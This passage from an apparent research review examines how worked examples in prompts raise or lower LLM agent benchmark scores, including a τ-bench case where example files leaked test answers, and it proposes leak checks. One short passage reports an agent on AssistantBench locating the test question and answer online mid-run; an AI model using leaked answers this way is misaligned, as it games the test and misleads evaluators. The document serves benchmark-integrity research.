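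Deleting the examples would make a poor zero-shot condition, because the agent would then see no commands at all. A better experiment would add a list of commands to every version of the prompt, including one without examples. In *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (2025), giving the agent its valid actions changed success rates by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments. Some studies still leave the list out, including *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), which relies on examples alone to show which actions exist.

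The list would have to give general command forms, not the actions possible at each moment. For *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) wrote a script that searches the places in a house for the object it needs, in a fixed order based on where such objects were in the training games. At each place it checks only whether the object is there, and once it finds the object, it carries out a fixed routine for the type of chore. The script solved all 134 games in 9.7 steps on average. It also solved all of them when it read only the list of currently possible actions, because "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" is on that list only if the bowl is in the cabinet.

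This result weakens both sides of the argument about reasoning. If a fixed routine can solve every game, an agent can score highly without much reasoning by copying the routine from a matching example. A lower score with an example that doesn't show the routine is also little evidence about whether the model could solve a problem that required reasoning.

### The later version and newer models

Bhambri and colleagues added a condition in which the examples contain actions but no thoughts. The GPT-4-0613 release solved 70% of the games with these examples and 26.7% with the original ones. When both examples came from another type of chore, it solved 3.3%, so the main finding held for this release too. Some figures in the revised tables are open to question. The baseline for GPT-3.5-Instruct is 50.7% instead of 44.7%, and the 2024 GPT-4 figures are attributed to an older release than the one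 named in the first version. For every model, the new 95% confidence intervals have the width expected from 100 games, which is too narrow for the models that played 60.

Two of the added models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, solved no ALFWorld games with any of the prompts. GPT-4o put explanations before its actions, so the harness could not parse its replies. Bhambri and colleagues chose not to write a more tolerant parser because they wanted to keep conditions the same for all models. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) measured a success rate of 65.7% for GPT-4o in another harness, with a different prompt that he had written for his own fine-tuned agent. GPT-4o's zero is therefore not evidence about its retrieval or reasoning.

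The same caution applies to the new results on WebShop, the simulated shop. GPT-3.5-Turbo with ReAct completed 1.04% of the purchases, and no model exceeded 10% under any prompt. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that their randomly chosen shopping tasks may have had less in common with the example than those in the original study. But *DICE* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists 28% for the same model and method on 500 WebShop tasks. A difference in the harness seems a more likely cause of most of that gap.

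Wang and colleagues also give a much higher baseline on ALFWorld, 57.5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo against Verma and colleagues' 27.6%. The 57.5% may not be a new measurement, which makes the comparison less reliable. For each of the six types of chore, the baseline matches, to the nearest whole game, the figure that Choudhury lists for the original ReAct study, which used PaLM, an older Google model. Two different models would rarely agree so closely.

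Nobody appears to have repeated the swap of example types with models from 2025 or 2026. Ordinary ReAct scores on ALFWorld are still uneven for such models. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-235B solved 61% of the games, with 96% on the simplest type and 38% on cooling tasks. The same study has no ReAct scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, because both kept producing malformed commands. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports ReAct scores between 14.9% and 38.8% for three models. One of them, Gemma 4 26B, solved 20.1% with ReAct and 65.7% in a harness that compares several possible actions before each step and keeps a memory of earlier ones. Neither study varied the examples, so the low scores can't be attributed to the examples, but the results show that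 newer models can still fail on ALFWorld because of the harness.

### Fifty-six examples for one benchmark

*DETOUR* (Li, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence, from a search benchmark in which every example was of the right kind. Its 1,011 questions are about things a person has half forgotten, such as the name of a film. The agent can search the web and question a second model, the memory agent, which has a file with an indirect clue and may only describe what is in it.

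The agent's prompt contains one worked example, made up of a question and a human annotator's reasoning. In one such record, the annotator is looking for a plugin for the website builder WordPress. After narrowing the options with a web search, the annotator asks the memory agent whether the logo shows an animal. The reply describes even sticks arranged horizontally, which the annotator connects with the strokes in Elementor's logo. Given the same question, GPT-5 repeatedly asked the memory agent for the answer itself, which the file didn't contain. An example can therefore show the agent how to use an unfamiliar tool, and the prompt tells it to apply "a similar type of logic".

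Li and colleagues drew 56 questions at random and used each in turn as the example, together with its annotator's reasoning. They kept the rest of the prompt unchanged and tested the agent on the same 100 other questions each time.

| Model | Lowest accuracy (%) | Highest accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.6 | 54.8 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5 | 45.5 | 59.6 | 14.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27.0 | 68.4 | 41.4 |

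Even if the example made no difference, chance would separate the highest and lowest of 56 runs. On 100 questions, chance variation between runs has a standard deviation of at most about 5 points, which gives an expected gap of at most about 23 points. The spreads for Gemini and GPT-5 are within that limit and could in principle be chance, but Kimi's is not. Repeated runs with a single example would measure the actual noise, and the main experiment gives a rough guide. Over three full runs, the 95% interval on text-only questions was 7.5 points either side of the mean for Gemini but only 1.5 for GPT-5. Much of Gemini's spread may therefore be noise, while GPT-5's is probably due more to the examples.

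In the main results on text-only questions, Kimi scored 21 points below GPT-5 and 3.5 points above Gemini. The choice of example moved Kimi's score by about twice its gap with GPT-5. The ranges in the table cannot be used to rank the models, because Kimi handles only text and so answered a different set of 100 questions.

Little is known about why some examples worked better than others. Li and colleagues roughly measured how much the annotator's reasoning dealt with the memory agent by counting uses of the word "memory" relative to the reasoning's length. The measure's rank correlation with accuracy was 0.21 for Gemini, 0.29 for GPT-5 and 0.25 for Kimi, and only the GPT-5 correlation was statistically significant. Examples that demonstrate the unfamiliar tool may help, but this measure accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in rank.

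### Transferable and spurious content

Wang and colleagues offer a theory of why examples of the same kind can differ so much. They divide an example's content into transferable knowledge, which also applies to the new task, and spurious details, which belong only to the old one. In the lettuce example from ALFWorld, the fact that things get clean at the sink is transferable knowledge, while the lettuce's location on the dining table is a spurious detail.

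They draw this as a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

*ε* → *D* ← *TK* → *A*ₜ

Here *D* is the example (the demonstration), *ε* its spurious details, *TK* the transferable knowledge and *A*ₜ the agent's next action. The spurious details have no arrow to the action, so they should be irrelevant to it. But *D* is a collider, meaning a variable with two separate causes, here *ε* and *TK*. Fixing the value of a collider links its causes statistically, even if they were independent before, and putting a particular example in the prompt fixes *D*. The example mixes the rule about the sink with the place of the lettuce, and what the model treats as a detail affects what it treats as a rule. If it mistakes a detail for a rule, it may look for a knife on the dining table because the lettuce was there.

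The graph is missing an arrow straight from *D* to *A*ₜ, since the example is part of the model's input. This simpler path lets a spurious detail influence the action directly, so the collider is no longer needed to explain the influence. The division into two kinds of content is still useful.

From the graph, Wang and colleagues derive a rule for choosing examples. The best example *d* is the one with the lowest value of

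*J* = *I*(*d*; *TK*) − *β* · *I*(*TK*; *A*ₜ)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another, and *β* is a positive weight. The first term penalises detail, and the second rewards knowledge that helps to predict the next action. Neither quantity can be calculated directly. In practice, a small language model summarises the transferable knowledge in each example and in the current situation, and the method picks the example whose summary is most similar. The paper also proves that the rule gives a tighter upper bound on the difference between performance on known and new cases. A lower ceiling on an error does not guarantee a smaller error, so the case for the method rests on its results.

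On WebShop, choosing examples once per task raised success from 28% to 31.3%, and choosing them again at every step raised it to 35%. The corresponding scores were 32.1%, 36.3% and 41.4% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Three selected examples did about as well on HotpotQA as six random ones. These gains are consistent with the advantage of similar examples on AppWorld, but they are not a test of the division into transferable and spurious content. Testing that would require changing only the spurious details.

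Several of the changes that Verma and colleagues made come close to this. Goal locations, names and unnecessary searching are mostly spurious, and changing them had little clear effect, except in the flawed synonym test. Replacing the type of chore removed commands and procedures, which are transferable, and the success rate collapsed. On ALFWorld, missing knowledge seems to have hurt the agents much more than misleading details did.

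### The example as a setting of the test

When a benchmark's prompt contains a worked example, the published score is S(*m*, *c*ₑ, *j*), where *c*ₑ is the harness with one particular example *e*. Readers usually aren't told how the author chose that example or how a different one would have changed the score. DETOUR's appendix gives the prompt with placeholders where the example belongs, even though the paper shows how much the example can matter.

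A more informative score would be the average over *K* examples,

S̄(*m*) = (1/*K*) · Σₑ S(*m*, *c*ₑ, *j*),

together with the spread of the individual scores. All models should get the same examples, so that the author can also see whether the difference between two models depends on the choice. This need not be expensive. The experiment by Li and colleagues required 5,600 attempts per model, but ten examples on 100 questions would take 1,000, about as many as a single pass through DETOUR. The author should also publish the examples and name any model used to select them, because an example that suits one model can put another at a disadvantage.

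In ALFWorld tests by Bhambri and colleagues, editing the examples reversed the ranking of two models. With the original examples, Claude Opus solved 56.6% of the games and GPT-4-0613 solved 26.7%. With the thoughts removed from the same examples, Claude Opus solved 43.3% and GPT-4-0613 solved 70%. A benchmark author could have ranked either model first, depending on which version of the examples they used.

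## How worked examples lower a score

The examples that lowered ALFWorld scores the most were for a different type of chore from the one being tested. A correct, relevant example can also lower a score. Researchers have suggested that a model may copy superficial features of the example, explore less, imitate a weaker style of reasoning than its own, use up its context on unhelpful text, or answer in a form that the scorer parses incorrectly. Most experiments on these ideas used questions with a single answer, and only a few used agents.

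### Labelled examples in TraceBench

*TraceBench* (Bendinelli, Dox and Holz, 2026) tests whether agents can diagnose simple mechanical systems, such as a bouncing ball. A simulator records the ball's height, velocity and impacts, and in some recordings it changes one parameter, such as gravity or air drag, partway through. The agent receives ten recordings and has to decide for each whether a parameter changed and, if so, which one. It can write and run Python code, and its prompt normally describes the physics.

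The agent normally also has a folder of 15 or 18 labelled examples, with three recordings for each of the system's five or six possible answers. Each example has data and a correct label, but no thoughts or actions. The examples can show an agent what a change in gravity looks like but not how to look for one, so they are quite different from the trajectories in ALFWorld or AppWorld prompts.

Bendinelli and colleagues removed the examples in one ablation. In another, they removed the description of the physics and replaced the names of the measurements and answers with neutral labels. Because of the cost, they did this only for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at the higher of two noise levels. Each model made 15 attempts per condition, five for each of three systems, and so classified 150 recordings. The model submitted its answers directly in one version of the task and a Python script in the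 other. The researchers ran the script on the ten recordings the model had seen and on a much larger set it had not.

| Model and form of answer | With examples (%) | Without examples (%) | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, direct | 83.3 | 88.7 | +5.3 | −6.7 to 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5, script, seen recordings | 73.3 | 84.7 | +11.3 | −3.3 to 26.0 |
| GPT-5.5, script, unseen recordings | 54.7 | 50.6 | −4.1 | −11.9 to 4.5 |
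| Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct | 56.0 | 64.7 | +8.7 | −11.4 to 28.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, script, seen recordings | 54.7 | 65.3 | +10.7 | −5.0 to 27.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, script, unseen recordings | 44.0 | 44.4 | +0.4 | −8.7 to 9.5 |

On average, removing the examples raised accuracy by 4.2 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But all six intervals include zero, so the examples may have done harm, made no difference or helped a little. The average for GPT-5.5 combines gains on the recordings it had seen with a loss on those it had not. On the unseen recordings, its scripts did better with examples in 12 of the 15 matched attempts. This may be because an agent without examples concentrates on the ten test recordings and fits its script too closely to them.

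Removing the description had a much clearer effect. Accuracy fell by 20 to 32 points on the recordings the agents could see. On the unseen ones, it fell by 23.2 points for GPT-5.5 and 11.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the intervals for these drops includes zero. The examples probably added little to the description. When Bendinelli and colleagues trained conventional classifiers on the same labelled recordings, the best one with no extra information was right 28.0% of the time, compared with 18.9% for guessing.

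The examples also increase token use. Without them, GPT-5.5 used about 0.80 million tokens per attempt instead of 0.97 million when it answered directly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used 1.83 million instead of 2.80 million. Across the two models and the two forms of answer, removing the examples reduced token use by 18% to 34%. Removing the description shortened the prompt but raised total token use in three of the four cases, perhaps because the agents needed more analysis to make up for it. Higher token use is therefore a stronger argument against these examples than any proven loss of accuracy.

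### Whether examples discourage exploration

A typical worked example shows a successful run. Kim and Hwang (2025), in *CoEx*, argue that this biases an agent towards exploitation (repeating actions known to work) and away from exploration (trying actions whose results it doesn't yet know). They add that examples of single actions encourage the agent to plan only a short way ahead. They rely on earlier reinforcement learning research for the claim that models are poor at learning from context how to explore.

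Their own agent, CoEx, has a planner that sets subgoals, including exploratory ones such as investigating a trap door, and an actor that carries them out. After each subgoal, the system updates a record of places, objects and lessons. Kim and Hwang tested it with GPT-4o-mini on 20 text adventure games from the Jericho collection, where an agent must discover much of the information it needs. CoEx completed 55.5% of the intermediate goals on average and finished five games, whereas ReAct completed 36.4% and finished two.

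This result fits the argument but doesn't test it, because CoEx differs from ReAct in its planner and memory as well. CoEx's actor also still receives examples, which Kim and Hwang made by cutting whole trajectories into shorter pieces. Isolating the effect would have required removing the examples from one agent and counting how many new places or actions it tried.

Earlier results give the idea mixed support. Cutting the searching out of the ALFWorld examples helped GPT-4 but not the other three models. In AppWorld, examples seemed to help partly by showing the agent how to look things up. An example may therefore encourage exploration if the agent in it explores.

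### Copying the wrong features

There is better evidence that agents copy their examples. Verma and colleagues found that on ALFWorld, GPT-3.5-Instruct usually failed to put away two objects when its examples showed only one being put away, even though the examples contained every command it needed. They didn't compare these examples with a prompt that had none, so the result shows that copying can make one example worse than another, but not that it can make an example worse than having no example.

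Murty and colleagues tested a zero-shot agent, which did slightly better on ToolQA than an agent given randomly chosen examples. The second agent may have copied actions that belonged to other tasks, but the small difference is only weak evidence that the examples lowered its score.

The remaining experiments are larger, but they do not test agents. The model answers each question in a single reply, with no tools or environment, so there are no commands or long procedures for an example to demonstrate. These studies can show that a mechanism exists in language models, but not how much it matters over a run of 20 or 30 steps.

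### Imitating a weaker style of reasoning

Many examples for mathematics problems include a written solution as well as the answer. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, was meant to make models reason step by step instead of answering immediately. Many newer models already reason this way without examples, and an example may lead them to use a worse method than their usual one.

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They used three models from 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Mathstral, which was trained for mathematics. The examples were either the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K or correct solutions that the model had produced for the training problems. Pushkin and colleagues chose the examples at random and averaged the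 results over ten runs. For prompts with examples, the table gives the best score achieved with 1 to 16 examples.

| Prompt | Mathstral 7B (%) | Qwen2.5 7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| Human-written examples | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| The model's own solutions as examples | 83.6 | 89.6 | 77.7 |
| No examples, with "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
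| Own solutions, produced with that phrase | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

Human-written examples lowered Mathstral's accuracy by 9.6 points, and nearly all of this loss disappeared when the examples were Mathstral's own solutions. This is good evidence that the style of an example can lower accuracy even when its content is correct. The effect on Qwen2.5 was much smaller. The paper's text gives Qwen2.5's best score with human-written examples as 83.4%, which would be a loss of about 5 points, but the paper's table contains 87.6%, a loss of 1 point.

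The comparison does not show which aspect of the style was responsible. The human-written solutions may contain weaker reasoning, or the model may do worse because it has to adopt an unfamiliar layout. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gave Qwen2.5 models examples with solutions by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. These generally worked better than the usual examples, so the quality of the reasoning seems to matter. However, they seldom gave higher accuracy than a prompt with no examples.

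The closest result for agents comes from ALFWorld, where GPT-4-0613 did much better after Bhambri and colleagues removed the thoughts from its examples, possibly because it no longer had short, formulaic thoughts to imitate. But Claude Opus did worse after the same change, so the thoughts evidently helped some models.

### The cost of reading more text

A single human-written example reduced Mathstral's accuracy to about 72%, and with 16 examples it was still between 72% and 74%. If irrelevant text itself distracts a model, 16 examples should have done more harm than one. Qwen2.5's accuracy did fall slightly as the number of examples grew, from 86.9% with one to 84.5% with 16.

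Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of content more directly. They replaced half or all of the words in their examples with "XXX", or shuffled the words. In most settings, this made little difference to the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. They conclude that strong models largely ignore the examples. They also found that Qwen2.5-7B gave the examples little attention weight.

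"Ignore" is probably too strong a word. Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same accuracy on GSM8K with eight examples as with none, but the examples changed whether it answered correctly on 183 of 1,319 problems, about 14%. It missed 92 problems only without examples, 91 only with them, and another 91 under both prompts. Cheng and colleagues treat such differences as a bias that any prompt introduces.

This mechanism is still only a suggestion for agents, whose examples are much longer. On AppWorld, GPT-4o did slightly better with two well-chosen trajectories than with one, despite the extra text. None of the agent experiments described so far tested the mechanism directly by replacing a trajectory with unrelated text of the same length.

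### Answers that the scorer misreads

An example also shows the model how to present its answer. The scorer may mark equally good answers differently because of their presentation, which can make examples look better or worse than they are.

In the study by Cheng and colleagues, a scoring fault favoured prompts with examples. The instruction told the model to put its final answer in a box, using a standard formatting command, but common evaluation software took the last number in the reply as the answer. Without examples, models often used the box, and the software misread their replies. The examples ended with the phrase "So the answer is", and models that copied it were easier to score. Prompts with examples did better under the original scorer, but once Cheng and colleagues made the software read the number in the box, the prompt without examples gave the best results.

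Pushkin and colleagues found a more extreme case. Their simpler scorer looked for the four hash signs that precede each answer in GSM8K. With one example, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0%, because 96.5% of its replies contained no answer in the expected form. When the researchers instead prompted the model to extract the final number from the same solutions, the score was 86.9%. With 16 examples, the first method gave 81.1% and the second 84.5%. The extra examples had mainly taught the model to write the hash signs, but with the first method alone they would have seemed to greatly improve its mathematics.

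*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) describes the opposite case. Five models sorted 200 news articles into four categories, with between zero and eight examples in the prompt. They were scored by F1, which combines how often a model is right when it chooses a category with the share of that category's articles it finds, averaged over the four categories. Llama 3.3 70B scored lower with any number of examples than with none, but the first version of the paper's parser greatly exaggerated the drop.

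| Examples | Unreadable replies, first parser (%) | F1, first parser | F1, corrected parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5 | 0.796 | 0.907 |
| 1 | 40.0 | 0.542 | 0.757 |
| 2 | 62.0 | 0.366 | 0.635 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 0.304 | 0.715 |
| 5 | 76.0 | 0.256 | 0.785 |
| 8 | 51.5 | 0.513 | 0.781 |

The corrected parser tripled the score with five examples. The score still drops from 0.907 with no examples (95% interval 0.864 to 0.945) to 0.635 with two (0.574 to 0.694), and because the intervals do not overlap, the drop is too large to be chance. Dwivedi and Soni attribute it to real classification errors, because the corrected parser found a category in every reply at both settings.

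Their account of the parser leaves room for doubt. They say the first version failed when the model put the category inside a longer sentence. But the code they print searches the whole reply for each category name, so it should have found "World" in their example of a failure. That example is also longer than their 20-token limit on replies, so the reply would have been cut off before the category.

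The corrected parser can still assign the wrong label. It accepts the first category name it finds, and "world" and "business" are ordinary words that could appear in an explanation before the model's answer. Some of the remaining loss may therefore be another scoring artefact, and checking this would require a sample of the raw replies.

Copying could also have contributed to the lower score. With one, two or three examples, at least one of the four categories has no example, and the model may favour the categories it has seen. Five or eight examples can cover all four, and with that many the score partly recovers. Dwivedi and Soni instead propose that a few examples make the model reason about the examples themselves, while more examples return it to short answers. They tested neither explanation and used only one fixed set of examples.

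### Weak models, strong models and unfamiliar tasks

Some developers advise against examples for their strongest models. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, reports that few-shot prompting consistently lowered its performance, and recommends describing the problem and output format directly. DeepSeek also rewrote the few-shot prompts of several benchmarks as zero-shot prompts before testing R1 on them. OpenAI's 2025 guide to its reasoning models advised users to try a prompt without examples first and add some if necessary. Anthropic's 2025 documentation, however, recommended examples and described them as compatible with Claude's extended thinking.

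An independent experiment supports DeepSeek's warning. Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026), in *Absurd World*, gave models a short commentary on a penalty shootout and asked who had won. Some versions had unusual rules, such as a team scoring by missing the net. Without examples, DeepSeek-R1 answered every question correctly in all seven versions. With three solved questions in the prompt, its accuracy fell to between 88% and 98%.

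The average over all 14 models fell from 94.6% to 81.8%, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because Albright and colleagues drew the few-shot questions from the half that models had found harder in the zero-shot test. This selection could account for a good part of the average fall, though it probably doesn't explain the fall for DeepSeek-R1, which had made no errors on either half. The weakest model, Gemma 2 27B, fell the most, from an average of 74% to 35%. That is the opposite of what we would expect if examples helped weak models and hindered strong ones. Albright and colleagues say they don't know the cause.

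Other studies fit the claim better. After correcting the scorer, Cheng and colleagues found that examples clearly helped two older models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen-7B, and the very small Llama 3.2 1B. Most newer models, including some with only 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, did no better with examples than without. A model's age and training seem to matter as well as its size.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) make a broader comparison, of 28 models, in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their questions are about rules that allow exceptions, such as whether one can reasonably infer from "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" that Tweety flies. All ten models that scored below 60% without examples improved when given some, by an average of 14.6 points. The 13 that scored above 85% gained an average of only 0.3 points.

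These figures show that weak models gained more, but not that examples generally hindered strong ones. A model at 96% can gain at most 4 points, while one at 50% can gain up to 50. Since the answers were yes or no, a score well below 50% also suggests that a model misunderstood the question, which an example can easily correct. Results varied widely between models. Claude 3 Opus, the best without examples, lost 6.8 points, while the May 2024 version of GPT-4o gained 16.3.

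Several of these studies include Llama 3.1 8B, and the effect of examples on the model depended on the task and on the prompt they were compared with.

| Task for Llama 3.1 8B | Without examples (%) | With examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| News categories (F1 × 100) | 52.5 | 86.5 with one, 55.3 with eight |
| GSM8K, problem only | 67.3 | 80.3 |
| GSM8K, with "Let's think step by step" in the zero-shot prompt | 81.4 | 80.3 |
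| Rules with exceptions | 86.9 | 76.6 |

Every row used the same model, so the model's general strength cannot explain why examples helped in some rows and not in others. On GSM8K, the apparent benefit of examples disappeared when the zero-shot prompt included a five-word instruction. The examples had mostly led the model to write out its reasoning, which the instruction could also do.

The agent results also depend on what the model has already learned. Examples greatly helped GPT-4o on AppWorld and Qwen3-32B in the DOLORES harness, where the functions or the notation were unfamiliar. Grade-school mathematics is familiar to nearly every recent model, so an example adds little and may replace a good method with a worse one.

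## When the worked examples include test tasks: the case of τ-bench

On AppWorld, an example helped more when it came from a similar task. In the extreme case, the example is the test task itself, along with its solution. This happened in τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of a shop or an airline. Its repository has several ready-made harnesses. One of them, the few-shot agent, puts worked examples into the prompt, and some of those examples were test tasks.

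### How the leak came to light

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. For τ-bench, they used 50 airline tasks and the official few-shot agent, which loads its examples from the file "MockAirlineDomainEnv-few_shot.jsonl".

After the runs, they searched the logs with Docent, a tool that uses a language model (here GPT-5) to read each log and flag behaviour that fits a written description. Their description of cheating on τ-bench included access to leaked answers. The search led them to the example file, which contained tasks from the test set. By then, they had spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent.

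Kapoor and colleagues excluded all of the agent's scores and dropped its logs from their study of why agents fail, which reduced that study from 2,184 logs to 1,634. They removed the results on 8 December 2025, according to the changelog on the project's public leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*. The leaderboard now uses τ-bench's tool-calling agent, which works without examples.

Kapoor and colleagues don't report how many test tasks were in the file or how much the leak raised scores, and neither does the conference version, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026). It is also unclear whether anyone has corrected the file. In τ-bench's README, Yao and colleagues direct users to a successor, τ²-bench, which they say includes code fixes. A copy of that README in a fork of the repository contains no warning about the examples. The leak does not affect the leaderboard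 in the same README, which only has scores for harnesses without examples.

### How much a leak could add

Suppose that for a share *q* of the test tasks, the prompt contains the solution to the very task the agent is attempting. If the agent's success rate on those tasks is *p*₀ without the leak and *p*₁ with it, the leak raises the overall score by

Δ*S* = *q* · (*p*₁ − *p*₀),

which can't exceed *q* · (1 − *p*₀). For an agent that normally solves half the tasks, five exposed tasks out of 50 could add at most 5 percentage points, while 50 exposed tasks could add 50. The formula leaves out any help that a leaked solution gives on other, similar tasks.

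τ-bench's scorer checks the outcome of a run, so an agent that correctly copied a leaked solution would get full marks, just like one that worked it out. Zhang and colleagues tested the scorer by replaying a recorded run that had passed, without using a language model. The replay scored 1.0, but when they corrupted one of its changes to the database, it scored 0.0.

The few-shot agent still made serious mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. In another, GPT-5 failed to charge for an extra bag. They don't say whether these tasks were among the leaked ones, so the mistakes show only that the agent did not pass every task.

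Faults in the benchmark could make a leaked solution more useful to an agent. According to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page from the same leaderboard project, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictions with the policy. If the key is wrong, an agent that correctly follows the policy fails, but one that copies a solution made to match the key passes.

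The few-shot and tool-calling harnesses may differ in more than the leaked examples, so subtracting the tool-calling agent's score from the few-shot agent's would not give the size of the inflation. Scores can differ widely between harnesses even when neither has leaked examples. At its high reasoning setting, o4-mini solved 18% of the airline tasks in a general-purpose harness that Kapoor and colleagues built, and 56% in the tool-calling harness.

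A better estimate would come from running the few-shot agent with and without its examples, and scoring the exposed and unexposed tasks separately:

inflation on exposed tasks = (*E*₁ − *E*₀) − (*U*₁ − *U*₀)

Here *E* is the success rate on exposed tasks, *U* is the rate on unexposed tasks, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without examples. The second bracket measures the ordinary benefit of having examples, and subtracting it leaves the extra benefit of having the answer. This assumes that ordinary examples would help both groups equally. The result would also be very uncertain with only a few exposed tasks.

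Kapoor and colleagues argue that even a partial overlap invalidates the results. The overall score is invalid, but some of the data may still be usable. Their harness logs every call to the model, so anyone with access to the logs should be able to check which examples each agent was given, drop the exposed tasks and any close variants, and rescore the rest without running the agents again.

### How this differs from leakage in training data

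Leakage more often refers to test tasks in a model's training text. Developers seldom publish that text, so outsiders rely on indirect signs, such as a model completing a test question from its first few words. A leak in the prompt is much easier to prove, because anyone with the files can compare the examples with the test tasks.

A leak through the worked examples is also easier to fix, because deleting them removes it from the next run, whereas a model that has learned test answers in training can't easily be made to forget them. Training data differs between models, so one model may have seen the answers when another has not. With a leaked example file, every model tested with that harness gets the same answers, although some may make better use of them.

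An agent with web access can also come across answers during the test. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases of this on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was looking for the closest place to a state park where someone could still eat at 11 pm. It found the question in a dataset on the website Hugging Face, with the answer "McDonald's", and then planned a search to check that answer. Whether this kind of leak occurs depends on what the agent does in each run, whereas a leaked example is in the prompt from the start.

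Deleting a leaked example from the prompt may not be enough if it has been public for some time. Later models could have been trained on the file and on the past runs that Yao and colleagues publish in the same repository. The answers would then still be available to those models.

### Checks that would catch it

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that automated reading of logs is essential, since they could never have found the leak from final scores alone. But they could also have found it before paying for any runs, by comparing the example file with the test set. They recommend such a check for any test with worked examples.

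The comparison can start with exact matches between task descriptions, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. A search for long shared word sequences would also find lightly edited copies, provided it skips text that all tasks share, such as the airline's policy. Even if someone has completely rewritten the customer's request, two tasks with the same reservation number, payment method and sequence of tool calls are probably the same task.

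τ-bench's scorer would allow a stricter check. An evaluator could take the recorded actions from each example, replay them from the starting state of every test task, and look for full marks. This needs no calls to a language model and would catch a leaked solution however the request was worded. It would also raise some false alarms. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 5 of the 115 retail test tasks, because those tasks require no change to the database and no particular answer. Any example that changes nothing could match them by accident.

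A benchmark's developer can keep test tasks out of the worked examples by dividing the tasks into separate splits, one for examples and one for testing. τ²-bench has such splits, according to AfterQuery, a company that builds training data for agents. AfterQuery tested on 40 retail tasks from the test split.

A random split isn't always enough. Each AppWorld scenario, for example, has three variants, and a solution to one may need only a few changes to solve the others. If the developer split the tasks at random, many test tasks would have a variant among the examples, and a search for exact copies wouldn't find the overlap. Splitting by template avoids this by keeping all variants of a task on the same side. Zhang and colleagues note a similar risk for their own benchmark, which generates its data from random seeds. New seeds make it less likely that a model has memorised particular test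 items, but the model may still have learned the templates behind them.

If a benchmark has too few tasks to split into examples and test tasks, evaluators can rotate the examples, as DETOUR's developers did, as long as the agent is never shown a worked example of the task it is being tested on. If that task has variants, the evaluators would have to exclude those from the examples as well.

Reading the logs is still a useful final check because it can reveal leaks that nobody thought to look for. Its reliability is only partly known. Kapoor and colleagues checked 36 of Docent's flags on τ-bench by hand and agreed with 94% of them, but those flags were for mistakes in following instructions, not cheating. They did not measure how many cases Docent missed.

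### The few-shot agent on retail tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared all four harnesses that come with τ-bench: the tool-calling agent, the few-shot agent, ReAct, and Act, which is ReAct without the thoughts. They tested three models on the first 15 retail tasks, once per task, at temperature 0. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the three models tested, also played the customer throughout.

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
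|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 (11 tasks) | 0.667 (10) | 0.667 (10) |
| Few-shot | 0.733 (11) | 0.533 (8) | 0.600 (9) |
| Act | 0.667 (10) | 0.600 (9) | 0.667 (10) |
| ReAct | 0.533 (8) | 0.467 (7) | 0.400 (6) |

The few-shot agent solved as many tasks as the tool-calling agent with Sonnet, two fewer with Haiku and one fewer with GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues reran one combination, Sonnet with the tool-calling agent, without changing anything. Its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 because it solved two tasks that it had failed the first time. This difference of 0.133 is as large as the biggest difference between the two agents, so the comparison doesn't establish that the examples had any effect.

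A sign test leads to the same conclusion. It uses only the tasks that one harness solved and the other did not, and gives the probability that chance alone would split them at least as unevenly. For Haiku, the evidence of a difference would be strongest if the few-shot agent lost two tasks and gained none, and even then the p-value is 0.5. With 15 tasks, the p-value could fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if one harness solved at least six more tasks than the other, a difference of 0.4 in the score. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference even between tool-calling and ReAct, where GPT-4o's score fell by four tasks. They present all these figures as estimates only.

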